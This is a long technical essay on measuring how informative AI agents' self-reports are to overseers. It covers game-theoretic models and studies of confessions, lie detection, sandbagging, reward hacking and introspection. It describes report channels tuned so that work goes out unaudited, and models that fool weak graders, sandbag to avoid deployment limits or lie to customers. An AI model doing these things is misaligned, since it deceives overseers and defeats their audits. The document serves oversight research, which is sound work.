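Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. When b = 0.12, the intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, with midpoints of 0.13 and 0.63. At the boundary, the agent wants 0.38, halfway between the midpoints. In general, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, so the agent conveys no information once b reaches 1/4. For any b, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent reveals nothing.

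A better-informed agent can be less useful to the overseer. Suppose b is still 0.12, but the agent knows only which quarter of the range contains ω. It can report the quarter honestly, because exaggerating by one quarter would raise spending by 0.25, which would overshoot the agent's target by slightly more than an honest report undershoots it. The overseer's expected loss is 0.005, compared with 0.035 when the agent knows ω exactly. Exact knowledge ranks higher in Blackwell's order, but the overseer sees only what the agent chooses to report.

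### Choosing the report channel in advance

A developer who decides before any run how an agent will report has more power than the agent in a cheap-talk game. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes a sender who commits to a report channel and cannot alter or hide the result. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, so a "guilty" report is right exactly half the time. The judge knows how the investigation works but can't do better than follow its reports, so she convicts 60% of defendants.

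A developer who wanted as many releases as possible could do the same to the overseer with c = 0.08. When 20% of runs contain violations, the best channel for this has the reporter admit about 65% of them and never raise a false alarm. In 1,000 runs, the overseer reads about 130 admissions and 870 denials, and 8% of the denials are false. That rate is just low enough for the overseer to release the work after a denial, so 87% of the work goes out unaudited.

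This report has a raw accuracy of 93%, higher than report A or report B, and it dominates report B, but its value to this overseer is zero. Missed violations cost 0.070 per run and audits cost 0.010, for a total of 0.080, the same as auditing every run. Overseers with higher audit costs would gain from the report, but the developer has tuned it so that this overseer does not.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication in this setting, whereas in cheap talk it helps the reader under Crawford and Sobel's assumptions.

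*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cheap talk model fits AI agents, because language models write their advice after seeing the facts and cannot bind themselves to a reporting policy. That is true of a single reply. But a developer who fixes a language model's habits in training and publishes its error rates comes close to committing to such a policy, so cheap talk and commitment models both seem relevant.

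### Evidence the agent cannot fake

An agent's knowledge helps the overseer more reliably if the agent can prove what it says. In a voluntary disclosure game, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, like an agent that can either attach a signed test result or leave it out. Lichtig and Weksler (2023), in *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games*, prove that when the sender's evidence becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense, the receiver does at least as well in equilibrium, even though the sender always wants the receiver's action to be as high as possible.

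In a simple case of the audit problem, an agent that wants its work released has a test result in 90% of runs, and it attaches passes and hides failures. The test passes every clean run. If the test catches half of the violations, the risk of a violation after a pass is still 11%, so the overseer audits every run and the evidence has no value. If the test catches 90% of the violations, the risk after a pass is 2.4%. The overseer then releases the runs with a pass attached, audits the rest, and saves 0.041 per run.

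The proof uses an imitation argument like the one in Blackwell's theorem. Suppose a sharper test splits one old result into two. A receiver who could commit in advance to a response could treat both new results like the old one and so get the old outcome. An earlier theorem by Hart and colleagues shows that receivers in these games gain nothing from being able to commit, so even without commitment, the receiver does at least as well in equilibrium with the sharper test as with the old one.

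The theorem assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the state, and that in equilibrium senders lean toward the truth when they have nothing to gain by hiding it. It covers improvements in the quality of evidence, but not changes in how often the sender has evidence, which can reduce communication even when they seem to make the sender better informed. Lichtig and Weksler cite work showing that, if disclosure is costly, the receiver may be better off when the sender's information is blurred.

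Most self-reports fall between cheap talk and proof, since an agent can write something false but may be penalized if an audit exposes the lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models senders who lose more the bigger their lie. Almost every sender exaggerates, and readers allow for it, so they are not systematically fooled. A sender who told the truth would be worse off, because readers would discount that too. Reports approach the truth as the penalty for lying grows, but as it shrinks, more senders make the highest claims and readers can no longer tell them apart. An overseer who audits some runs at random and penalizes false reports therefore gets better information from the unaudited runs.

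### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models are as vague as the theory of cheap talk predicts. Each model saw a number ω and a bias b and sent one short message to a reader whose best action was ω. The prompt gave the model a payoff that was highest if the reader chose ω + b. The planned run used four models and 12,000 messages. The researchers then added four reasoning models and more prompts, for a total of 39,569 messages.

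They used normalized mutual information to measure how much the messages revealed about ω. It is 0 if a message gives no information about ω and 1 if the message identifies ω to within a twentieth of the range. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B because its output broke the required format too often.

| Bias b | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
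|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than the equilibrium allows. They generally stated the true number plus their bias, and at b = 0.01, 99.5% of their numbers were within 0.002 of ω + b. A reader who knows this can subtract b and lose nothing. Even a reader who believed the number would expect to lose only about b², or 0.014 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium. It made hardly any difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or told the model to maximize its own payoff.

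Most of the numbers were false as stated, so the experiment does not show that the models were honest. Nor does it show that they would exaggerate so transparently if vaguer messages lowered their loss. The reader was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it corrected for any consistent exaggeration. With that reader, sending the equilibrium's intervals would have raised the model's own loss at b = 0.12 from 0.014 to 0.050.

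The reasoning models could at least produce the equilibrium messages. When the prompt told them how many intervals to use, they named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models almost never did. No model had been trained against a reader who discounts exaggeration, and an agent trained this way might learn to add more than b.

### More information can mean less deference

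Even an agent that shares the overseer's goals may respond to information in surprising ways. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a human and an AI each see part of the situation and receive the same payoff. The AI can act at once, shut itself down, or wait and let the human decide whether it should act. In one example, the AI has code for deleting files. It knows whether the code is type A or type B, but only the human can see which version of the operating system is running. All six combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

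| System version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI always to wait and for the human to approve only if the version is 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1.

If the human can now see the full version number, the best plan is for the AI to run code A without asking and to wait only with code B, which the human approves on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI now defers in only half of the cases. If it still always waited, the average payoff would be only 7/6. By waiting only with code B, the AI tells the human which code it has, so deferring works as a kind of self-report.

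Blackwell's theorem has a counterpart for teams, which Garber and colleagues take from Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya. One arrangement of information is at least as good as another for every shared payoff exactly when the second is a "coordinated" garbling of the first. A coordinated garbling adds noise to each party's observation separately, although both can use a common random number. The noise added to one party's observation can't depend on the other's observation, because it could then pass one party's knowledge to the other.

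More information therefore never lowers the best joint payoff, but it can make the AI defer more or less often. The same is true of allowing the AI more messages. If it can report everything it saw, always deferring is one of the best plans. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can switch it from always deferring to almost never deferring. A company that expanded an agent's reports to make it ask permission more often could find that it asks less often.

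These results assume that payoffs are fully shared, that the game lasts one round, that asking the human does not itself reduce the payoff and that the human is rational. If the human instead ignores what the AI's decision to wait reveals, giving them more information can lower the payoff. If the shared payoff leaves out something people care about, such as keeping control, the plan with the highest payoff may not be the one they should want.

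### Should evaluators score honesty or informativeness?

An agent that always reports the opposite of the truth gives an overseer who knows this as much information as an honest agent would. Informativeness therefore doesn't measure honesty, so people who care about honesty have a good reason not to rely on it. They can also argue that an overseer can take true reports at face value but has to reinterpret a liar's reports, which become harmful if the overseer does so incorrectly. The argument for scoring informativeness is that raw accuracy rewards empty reports, such as "no violation" every time. The choice of score matters most when the score is also used for training, as it is when developers train models to confess.

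The disagreement depends on whether the overseer can learn the conversion table and keep it current. If an update makes the always-wrong agent truthful and the overseer unknowingly keeps reversing its reports, the loss at c = 0.08 rises from 0.016 to 0.264 per run. If the chance of such an unnoticed change is more than about 26%, the overseer does better to ignore the agent and audit everything.

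Learning a table takes time even when the agent is honest, because honest agents make mistakes too. After "no violation", the risk is 5.3% with report A and 11.2% with report B, and an overseer who knew only that both agents were sincere couldn't tell which one is safe to release at c = 0.08. To establish with reasonable confidence that report A's risk is below 8%, the overseer needs about 270 audits of runs reported as clean. An overseer who began by auditing everything would reach that number after about 350 runs. If the developer replaced the agent every 350 runs, the overseer would never finish the table in time to skip an audit.

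Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran into this problem. Their planned method converted the first number in each message into an estimate of ω, which worked as long as the models sent plain numbers. When a new prompt led GPT-5.5 to send intervals, the method misread them and estimated the information in its messages as 0.17 at b = 0.01. A method that could read intervals gave 0.54. The researchers noticed the error only because they checked the raw messages, and no diagnostic within the original method could have revealed it. An overseer's table could fail in the same way after a change in wording that doesn't affect what the agent knows.

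A table can also go out of date because the overseer uses it. In the cheap-talk game, if the overseer subtracts b, the agent has a reason to add 2b. Kartik's model has the opposite problem, because an overseer who expects exaggeration will misread an agent that has become honest.

Informativeness is therefore the better guide for an overseer who audits regularly, sees many runs from one version of an agent and can rely on its habits staying the same. Face-value truth is more useful to an overseer who changes models every few weeks and rarely learns what happened. Even then, a proper score such as the Brier score is a better measure than raw accuracy, because it also rewards informativeness.

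### Scoring reports without known answers

All of these scores require an evaluator who knows what happened. Peer prediction methods are for cases where nobody does. They reward a report that helps predict what others report about the same thing.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer twice, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

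log P(target's answer, given the second model's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The method repeats this for every pair of answers. It also rewards the expert for assigning high probabilities to the answers the models gave.

The agent behind report A and the independent second agent, which has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.075, illustrate why honest reports score higher. The second agent reports "violation" in 18% of all runs, but in 42.5% of the runs where the first agent finds one. If the first agent finds a violation and reports it, its expected score is 0.16, using natural logarithms. If it reports "no violation" instead, its expected score is −0.19, because the expert then expects the second agent to report "no violation" too, and it often doesn't.

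If all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, Qiu and colleagues' method makes honesty an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. If their beliefs differ within limits and the pool of participants and experts is large and representative, a slightly modified version is still approximately truthful.

In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores from an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Retraining on a judge's direct ratings of the answers worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. In separate tests, judges were worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew.

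Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model whether two responses describe the same source, which is a simpler question than which response is better. The score is the share of matching pairs the model recognizes plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. This is Peirce's 1884 measure, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, applied to pairs. An empty report scores 0, because nobody can tell which source it came from.

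This method defends against gaming because distorting a report is a form of garbling, which cannot increase the information the report shares with another agent's. In tests with four kinds of tampering, the method ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair that included a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time. Direct quality judgments from the same language model did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

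But the underlying information measure doesn't depend on which label has which meaning, so an agent that consistently swapped "violation" and "no violation" would get the same score. Peer prediction would give a lower score to a single agent that did this, because the expert would interpret the labels in their usual sense and be misled. If all the agents made the same swap and the experts adjusted to it, the scores would be the same as under honest reporting.

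Collusion between agents is a more general problem, because Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only an agent that lies alone. Shared mistakes are also a problem, since two models with the same misconception predict each other well. For self-reports, the method also needs a second source of information about the same fact. Another agent can review the code and independently report whether it breaks an instruction, but that agent may have no independent evidence of whether the first agent read the instruction and chose to ignore it.

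## What measurements of current models' self-reports show

An overseer needs the hit rate and false-alarm rate of an agent's report to calculate its value, but researchers seldom publish both. The available figures suggest that current models' admissions about work they have just finished can be very informative, while their predictions of their own behavior and ratings of their internal states are much less so.

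### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a confession, a second output after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way.

The method depends on keeping two rewards separate. The main answer earns a reward for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the main answer's reward. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep any reward it gained by cheating and earn another for admitting it. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI applied this step in a quarter of the training.

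The model might still learn to fool whatever scores its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half the time. But the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than denying it.

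OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak judge to grade both outputs. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write false counts such as "(12)" after its sentences, and the judge missed more and more violations. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its violations. Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also highly accurate when the answer had followed the instructions, so the model was not just confessing every time. However, the experiment did not penalize admissions. If a developer later used them to train away the bad behavior, that training would also reward the model for hiding it.

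### What the 4.4% figure means

OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. It is easy to mistake this for the miss rate, the share of violations that the model does not admit. But 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those without a violation, so

miss rate = 4.4% / (share of cases with a violation)

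The miss rate is 8.8% if half of the cases contain a violation and 44% if a tenth do. A model that never confessed would also score 4.4% if it broke its instructions in 4.4% of cases, and one that always confessed would score a perfect 0%.

Averaging over tests can hide a failure in one of them. Suppose violations occur in 80% of cases in one test and 5% in another, and the model fails to confess 5% of the violations in the first test and 96% in the second. Unconfessed violations then make up 4% of cases in the first test and 4.8% in the second, an average of 4.4%. The real results also varied. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a newsletter's account of the research, says the model confessed to at least half of its misbehavior in all but one of 12 evaluations.

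The same account gives all four outcomes for the five hallucination tests, in which the model might make up facts:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The hit rate is therefore 39.2/42.1, or about 93%, and the false-alarm rate is 11.0/53.2, or about 21%. The four shares add up to only 95.3%, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 84% to 94% and the false-alarm rate from 19% to 27%, depending on where the missing cases belong.

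If an agent in the audit problem admitted violations at the same rates, a confession would raise the probability of a violation from 20% to 53%, and no confession would lower it to about 2%. At an audit cost of c = 0.08, the report would be worth 0.038 per run, slightly more than report D and well over half the value of a perfect report (0.064). Its raw accuracy would be 82%, barely better than the 80% for an agent that always reports "no violation". If all the missing cases were unconfessed hallucinations, the report would be worth 0.021, about the same as report A.

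The false-alarm rate limits the value of this self-report, and the 4.4% figure leaves it out. An overseer with an audit cost of 0.6 would gain nothing from the self-report, because even after a confession the work is too likely to be clean to justify an audit.

### Did the training add information?

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. A judge model sorted each confession into one of five categories, based on whether it admitted that bad behavior broke an objective, mentioned the behavior elsewhere, expressed uncertainty about whether it happened, left it out or denied it. The researchers showed the results separately for cases with and without the bad behavior, which makes the confession a report channel with five possible reports.

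When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to report breaking an objective and less likely to report being unsure. Training had little effect on the model's reports when it had behaved well.

An overseer may gain less from this change than the increase in admissions suggests, depending on how often the original model said "unsure" after good behavior. If it hardly ever did, the overseer could already have treated "unsure" as an admission, and training would have replaced it with a clearer label without adding information.

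In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Admissions of sandbagging appeared to fall after training. But in most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers and left out only that it did so to stay below the limit. That missing reason is important to an overseer investigating intent, but not to one who only needs to know whether the answers are wrong.

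It is also unclear whether training made the model more honest. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. If the model rarely lied in its confessions before training, the improvement may have come from more thorough checking. A better test of honesty would start with a model that lies in its confessions and measure whether training stops it.

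For an overseer, how the hit and false-alarm rates change matters more than why. More thorough checking can raise the hit rate without adding false alarms, which makes the reports at least as useful for every decision. A model that became more willing to admit faults would produce more hits and more false alarms, which would help only some overseers. The small change in clean cases favors more thorough checking as the explanation, but the researchers pooled all their tests for that comparison, so they could have missed an increase in false alarms on one test.

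Confessions also leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues note that a model's chain of thought may reveal these because it has no fixed format. They gave monitors confessions in addition to the chain of thought or instead of it, mostly on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. Monitors with confessions often did worse than those with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped.

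### Asking a model whether it lied

Ren and colleagues used the MASK test to see whether models would admit to lies they had told under pressure. After each response, they asked a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned role. The model's answer agreed with the test's label in 83.6% of cases, excluding those where it had been evasive.

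This is raw accuracy, and very different reports can produce the same figure. Suppose half of the responses were lies. The model could have admitted every lie but also confessed to lying in 32.8% of its truthful responses, or it could have admitted only 67.2% of its lies and made no false admissions. In the audit problem at c = 0.08, the first report would be worth 0.043 and the second only 0.004.

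Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of truthful cases that the report correctly clears, is a better summary. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses it to score both confessions and yes-or-no answers about whether a response was truthful. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common lies are, and garbling a better-than-chance report can't raise it. But because it is a single number, it ranks report A (85%) above report B (74.5%) for every overseer, even though B is better for those with high audit costs.

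An evaluator can't measure how often a model falsely confesses without enough truthful responses, where the model has nothing to confess. One of the researchers' models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave so few truthful responses in the development set that they had to generate 300 more and use a looser definition of truthfulness.

According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, Anthropic researchers asked 32 models with different kinds of dishonesty to classify their own statements as truthful or not, which gave an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true statement, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

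An AUROC of 0.82 shows that the answers carry a good deal of information, but it doesn't determine their value. If a higher score always makes a lie more likely, an overseer who picks the best cutoff could have a hit rate 40 to 64 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, depending on the shape of the ROC curve. The gap for report A is 70 points. Two curves with the same area can also cross.

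The study's best lie-detection method, which used a model trained for honesty as the classifier, raised the AUROC only to 0.88. Honesty training had a much larger effect on what the models said. Training on data unrelated to the tests raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and prompting raised it further to 65%. An overseer has fewer lies to catch when a model lies less often, but the remaining lies may be no easier to tell from honest reports.

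Some of these results may also depend on wrong labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that a test of lie detection needs models that believe the opposite of what they say, and show that many models trained to lie don't verifiably meet this condition. If a model has come to believe the falsehood it was trained to tell, it is being honest when it denies lying, but the evaluator counts the denial as a missed lie. To avoid this problem, they built 13 models with verified beliefs. Training a detector isn't a reliable solution either, since Anthropic reports that in some tests fine-tuned detectors barely beat prompted ones, and that larger prompted models often did better than both.

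### Predictions of a model's own behavior

An overseer might also ask an agent how it would behave in a situation that nobody has tested. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied such predictions in 12 model configurations from six labs, using nine tests of behaviors such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees. For each test, they measured how often a model showed the behavior under different conditions, then checked whether its predictions tracked those rates.

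| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate of its own rate | +0.04 |
| Its estimate for capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Its choice between two situations | +0.22 |
| Its estimate of its own rate after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its estimate for capable AI agents after seeing the questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' estimates of their own rates after seeing the questions | +0.35 |
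| Other models' measured behavior | +0.53 |

If a prediction has a correlation of r with the outcome, the best linear fit explains r² of the variation in the outcome. That is less than 0.2% for a correlation of 0.04, about 5% for 0.22 and 28% for 0.53. Asking a model to choose between situations therefore gives much better information than asking it directly, but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

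The models also understated harmful behavior. On average, they estimated their own rates to be 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general. A reader with a conversion table could correct a steady bias like this one, but not Llama 3.3 70B's predictions of how often it would give in to users. Those predictions had no value because the model predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, although its actual rate varied.

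Direct self-reports added almost no value. Once the researchers accounted for other models' behavior, the remaining correlation was +0.04 (confidence interval −0.06 to +0.14). For predictions made after seeing the test questions, it was +0.12. An overseer who already knows how similar models behave should expect to learn little by asking the agent about itself.

An average correlation can hide useful reports, because strong positive and negative correlations cancel out even though a reader who knew the direction of each could use both. Blandfort and Pawar found some reversed predictions in the test of giving in to users. But direct self-reports had weak average correlations in all nine tests, from −0.11 to +0.19, and they concluded that the reversals didn't change the overall result.

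A questionnaire about general tendencies was no better at telling models apart. Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and Contreras compared the answers with 151 people's ratings of samples of the models' writing.

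Across five traits, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. The highest was 0.40 for verbosity, but with only 25 models, its confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

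The models' answers were highly consistent, but this is not evidence that they were informative, since an agent that always reports "no violation" is also perfectly consistent.

Contreras also found reason to be cautious about using language models to judge self-reports. On responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. An evaluator who treated the models' ratings as correct would have greatly overestimated the value of the self-reports. Studies of confessions also rely on model judges, although checking whether a confession mentions a specific act is easier than rating a personality trait.

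### Reports about internal processing

A model might have better access to what is happening inside it than to its general habits. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested this on eight open-weight models. In some runs he altered a model's internal activity while it worked on an ordinary test question, and in others he altered nothing. He then asked the model whether anything had changed. Because he knew which runs he had altered, he could measure how often the model detected a real change (the hit rate) and how often it reported a change when there was none (the false-alarm rate).

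In the largest set of runs, with 11,216 matched pairs from two models, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in all 94 altered and all 96 unaltered runs with a usable answer. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95% of altered runs, but also in 90% of unaltered runs.

Qwen's stated confidence carried some information about whether a run had been altered, although its yes-or-no answers carried none. Confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in unaltered ones, with an AUROC of 0.647, so an overseer who treated low confidence as a warning could do better than chance. An evaluator who records only the answers loses this information.

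Reported confidence gives limited information about whether an alteration occurred. If lower confidence always makes an alteration more likely, the best confidence cutoff has a hit rate 16 to 29 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Ferrara also selected this result as the largest of eight without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it needs replication.

The models' internal activity contained much more information about the alterations than their reports did. A simple classifier that read this activity correctly identified new runs as altered or unaltered 96% of the time for Qwen and 75% for Mistral. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report this kind of alteration. On new examples, it reported a change in all 100 altered runs and none of the 100 unaltered ones. So training can make uninformative self-reports almost perfectly accurate, at least for this narrow question.

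Failures to answer can also be informative. In one set of runs, 14.4% of answers were unusable after an alteration, compared with 11.1% without one. If an overseer initially put the chance of an alteration at 20%, an unusable answer would raise it to about 24%. Evaluators often drop these cases, but an overseer can count them as a third kind of report.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models hold 100 conversations each and asked them to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were. The researchers compared the ratings with linear probes, which estimate each state from the model's internal activity.

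Asking for a rating changed what the probes measured. The typical shift was 3.1 standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the previous response caused a shift of the same size. Where ratings and probes had a significant positive link, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when the researchers read it before the question and 13.6% when they read it afterward. The rating is therefore better evidence of the model's state while answering than of its state before the question, which is the one the overseer wanted to know about.

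The ratings also didn't clearly distinguish one state from another. Only nine of the 32 combinations of model and state had a rating more closely linked to the probe for that state than to any of the other three. The probes passed two separate checks but are still only estimates, so a rating might reflect something real that they miss, though an overseer would have no way to tell when it does.

### Guessing and saying "I don't know"

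A model also reports on its knowledge when it declines to answer a question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis published guessing rates for leading models in October and November 2026. A model's guessing rate is how often it guesses instead of answering "I don't know" on questions it can't answer correctly. If "I don't know" is the report, the guessing rate is its miss rate. The false-alarm rate is how often the model answers "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly.

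A model with a low guessing rate can give less reliable answers than one with a high rate. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 700 of 1,000 questions. The first guesses on 10% of the questions it can't answer, but also declines 90% of those it can. The second guesses on 50% of the questions it can't answer and declines only 2% of those it can. Guesses then make up 30% of the first model's answers (30 of 100), but only about 18% of the second's (150 of 836).

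| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 686 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 150 |
| "I don't know" when it knows | 630 | 14 |
| "I don't know" when it doesn't know | 270 | 150 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 30% | 18% |

The cautious model declines 90% of all questions whether or not it knows the answer, so its "I don't know" carries no information. The bold model's "I don't know" is right more than nine times out of ten. Ranking the two by guessing rate would put the cautious model's uninformative report first. Counting every declined question as one the model couldn't answer makes this error worse, because each needless "I don't know" then lowers the guessing rate further.

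Real models may not differ this much. A low guessing rate could come from good self-knowledge or from a general reluctance to answer, and an evaluator can't tell which from the rate alone. They would also need to know how the model would have answered the questions it declined.

### Which figures can be compared

Only a few of these studies give both rates for a yes-or-no report. The last two columns below show how likely an overseer should consider the fault or alteration after each report, assuming it occurs in 20% of runs.

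| Report | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, trained to confess: "I hallucinated" | 93% | 21% | 53% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B: "my processing changed" | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: "my processing changed" | 0% | 0% | – | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to detect changes: "my processing changed" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

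The trained Qwen report dominates the other two reports about altered processing. It can't be ranked against the hallucination confession, because they concern different facts.

Most of the other figures can't go in the table because at least one necessary number is missing. Including OpenAI's 4.4% would require the share of cases with violations and the false-alarm rate. Including Ren and colleagues' 83.6% would require separate results for lies and truthful responses. For an AUROC, the table would require the full ROC curve, and for a correlation, the full pattern of predictions and outcomes. Until researchers publish these numbers, an overseer can't use the results to decide which model's admissions are safer to act on.

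## Designing an evaluation of honest reporting

Researchers could supply most of these missing numbers with little extra work if they planned for them before running any agents. An evaluation useful to overseers takes eight steps, starting with identifying the decisions they face.

### 1. Name the state and the decisions

The state has to be a fact that someone can check without reading the report. "The agent changed a file that the user had put off limits" works well because the log shows whether it happened. Two careful reviewers may label the same run differently if the state is "the agent behaved badly", so that is a poor choice.

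The list of decisions determines how detailed the state must be. An overseer who can only audit or release needs two states, while one who might suspend the agent needs states that also distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations. If nobody knows the losses, the evaluator can specify a range of audit costs instead.

Whoever labels the runs should see the log and the finished code but not the agent's report. A labeler who has just read "all instructions followed" may stop looking for violations, and the report will then seem more accurate than it is.

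Evaluators often use a language model as the judge, and its mistakes distort both rates. Suppose a judge flags 90% of violations and 5% of clean runs, whatever the agent reports. In 1,000 runs with 200 violations, it misses 20 violations and wrongly flags 40 clean runs. The agent behind report B (hit rate 0.50, false-alarm rate 0.01) admits 10 of the 20 missed violations, and these count as false alarms. This raises its measured false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.3%. Its measured hit rate falls from 50% to 41% because it rarely reports a violation in the 40 wrongly flagged runs.

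A standard correction undoes this if the evaluator knows the judge's own error rates:

true share = (share flagged − judge's false-alarm rate) / (judge's hit rate − judge's false-alarm rate)

The judge flags 22% of all runs, so the corrected violation rate is (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 20%. Among runs where B made an admission, the judge flags 83.7%, which the formula corrects to 92.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to benchmark scores, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates.

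The denominator is Peirce's 1884 measure, applied to the judge. When it is small, the correction magnifies every error in the estimates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against measuring the judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 on Peirce's measure for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better one was worse. Evaluators who compare two agents should therefore hand-label a sample of each agent's runs.

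### 2. Include clean runs and publish both rates

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) sorted agents' final reports after rule violations into five types, from disclosure to a false report of compliance. Gemma 4 26B, for example, falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 violations. An overseer can use these counts to calculate how often an agent admits its violations, but needs the same counts for runs without violations to know how strongly an admission indicates a violation. A single pooled figure, such as OpenAI's 4.4%, is even harder to use.

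*The Agent Knew* (2026) gives both rates for a different signal. In a customer-service test, four models made 894 changes to customers' records, of which 227 broke policy. Before 26% of those 227, the model told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. No such statement came before any of the other 667 changes, which puts the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate at about 0.45%. Even if the rate were that high, a false statement of this kind would raise the probability of a violation from 20% to about 94%. However, an overseer has to check the agent's statement against the record to use this signal.

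The clean runs should come from the same tasks as the violations, including runs where the agent had an incentive to commit a violation but didn't. On easy tasks, an agent has little reason to suspect it has committed a violation, so its false-alarm rate can look lower than it will be in real work.

### How many clean runs?

Suppose an overseer with an audit cost of c = 0.8 is considering report B. An admission justifies an audit only if it makes a violation at least 80% likely, which means odds of 4 to 1. With violations in 20% of runs and a hit rate of 0.50, the condition is

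(0.2 × 0.50) / (0.8 × f) > 4

so the false-alarm rate f must be below 0.1/3.2, or 3.1%.

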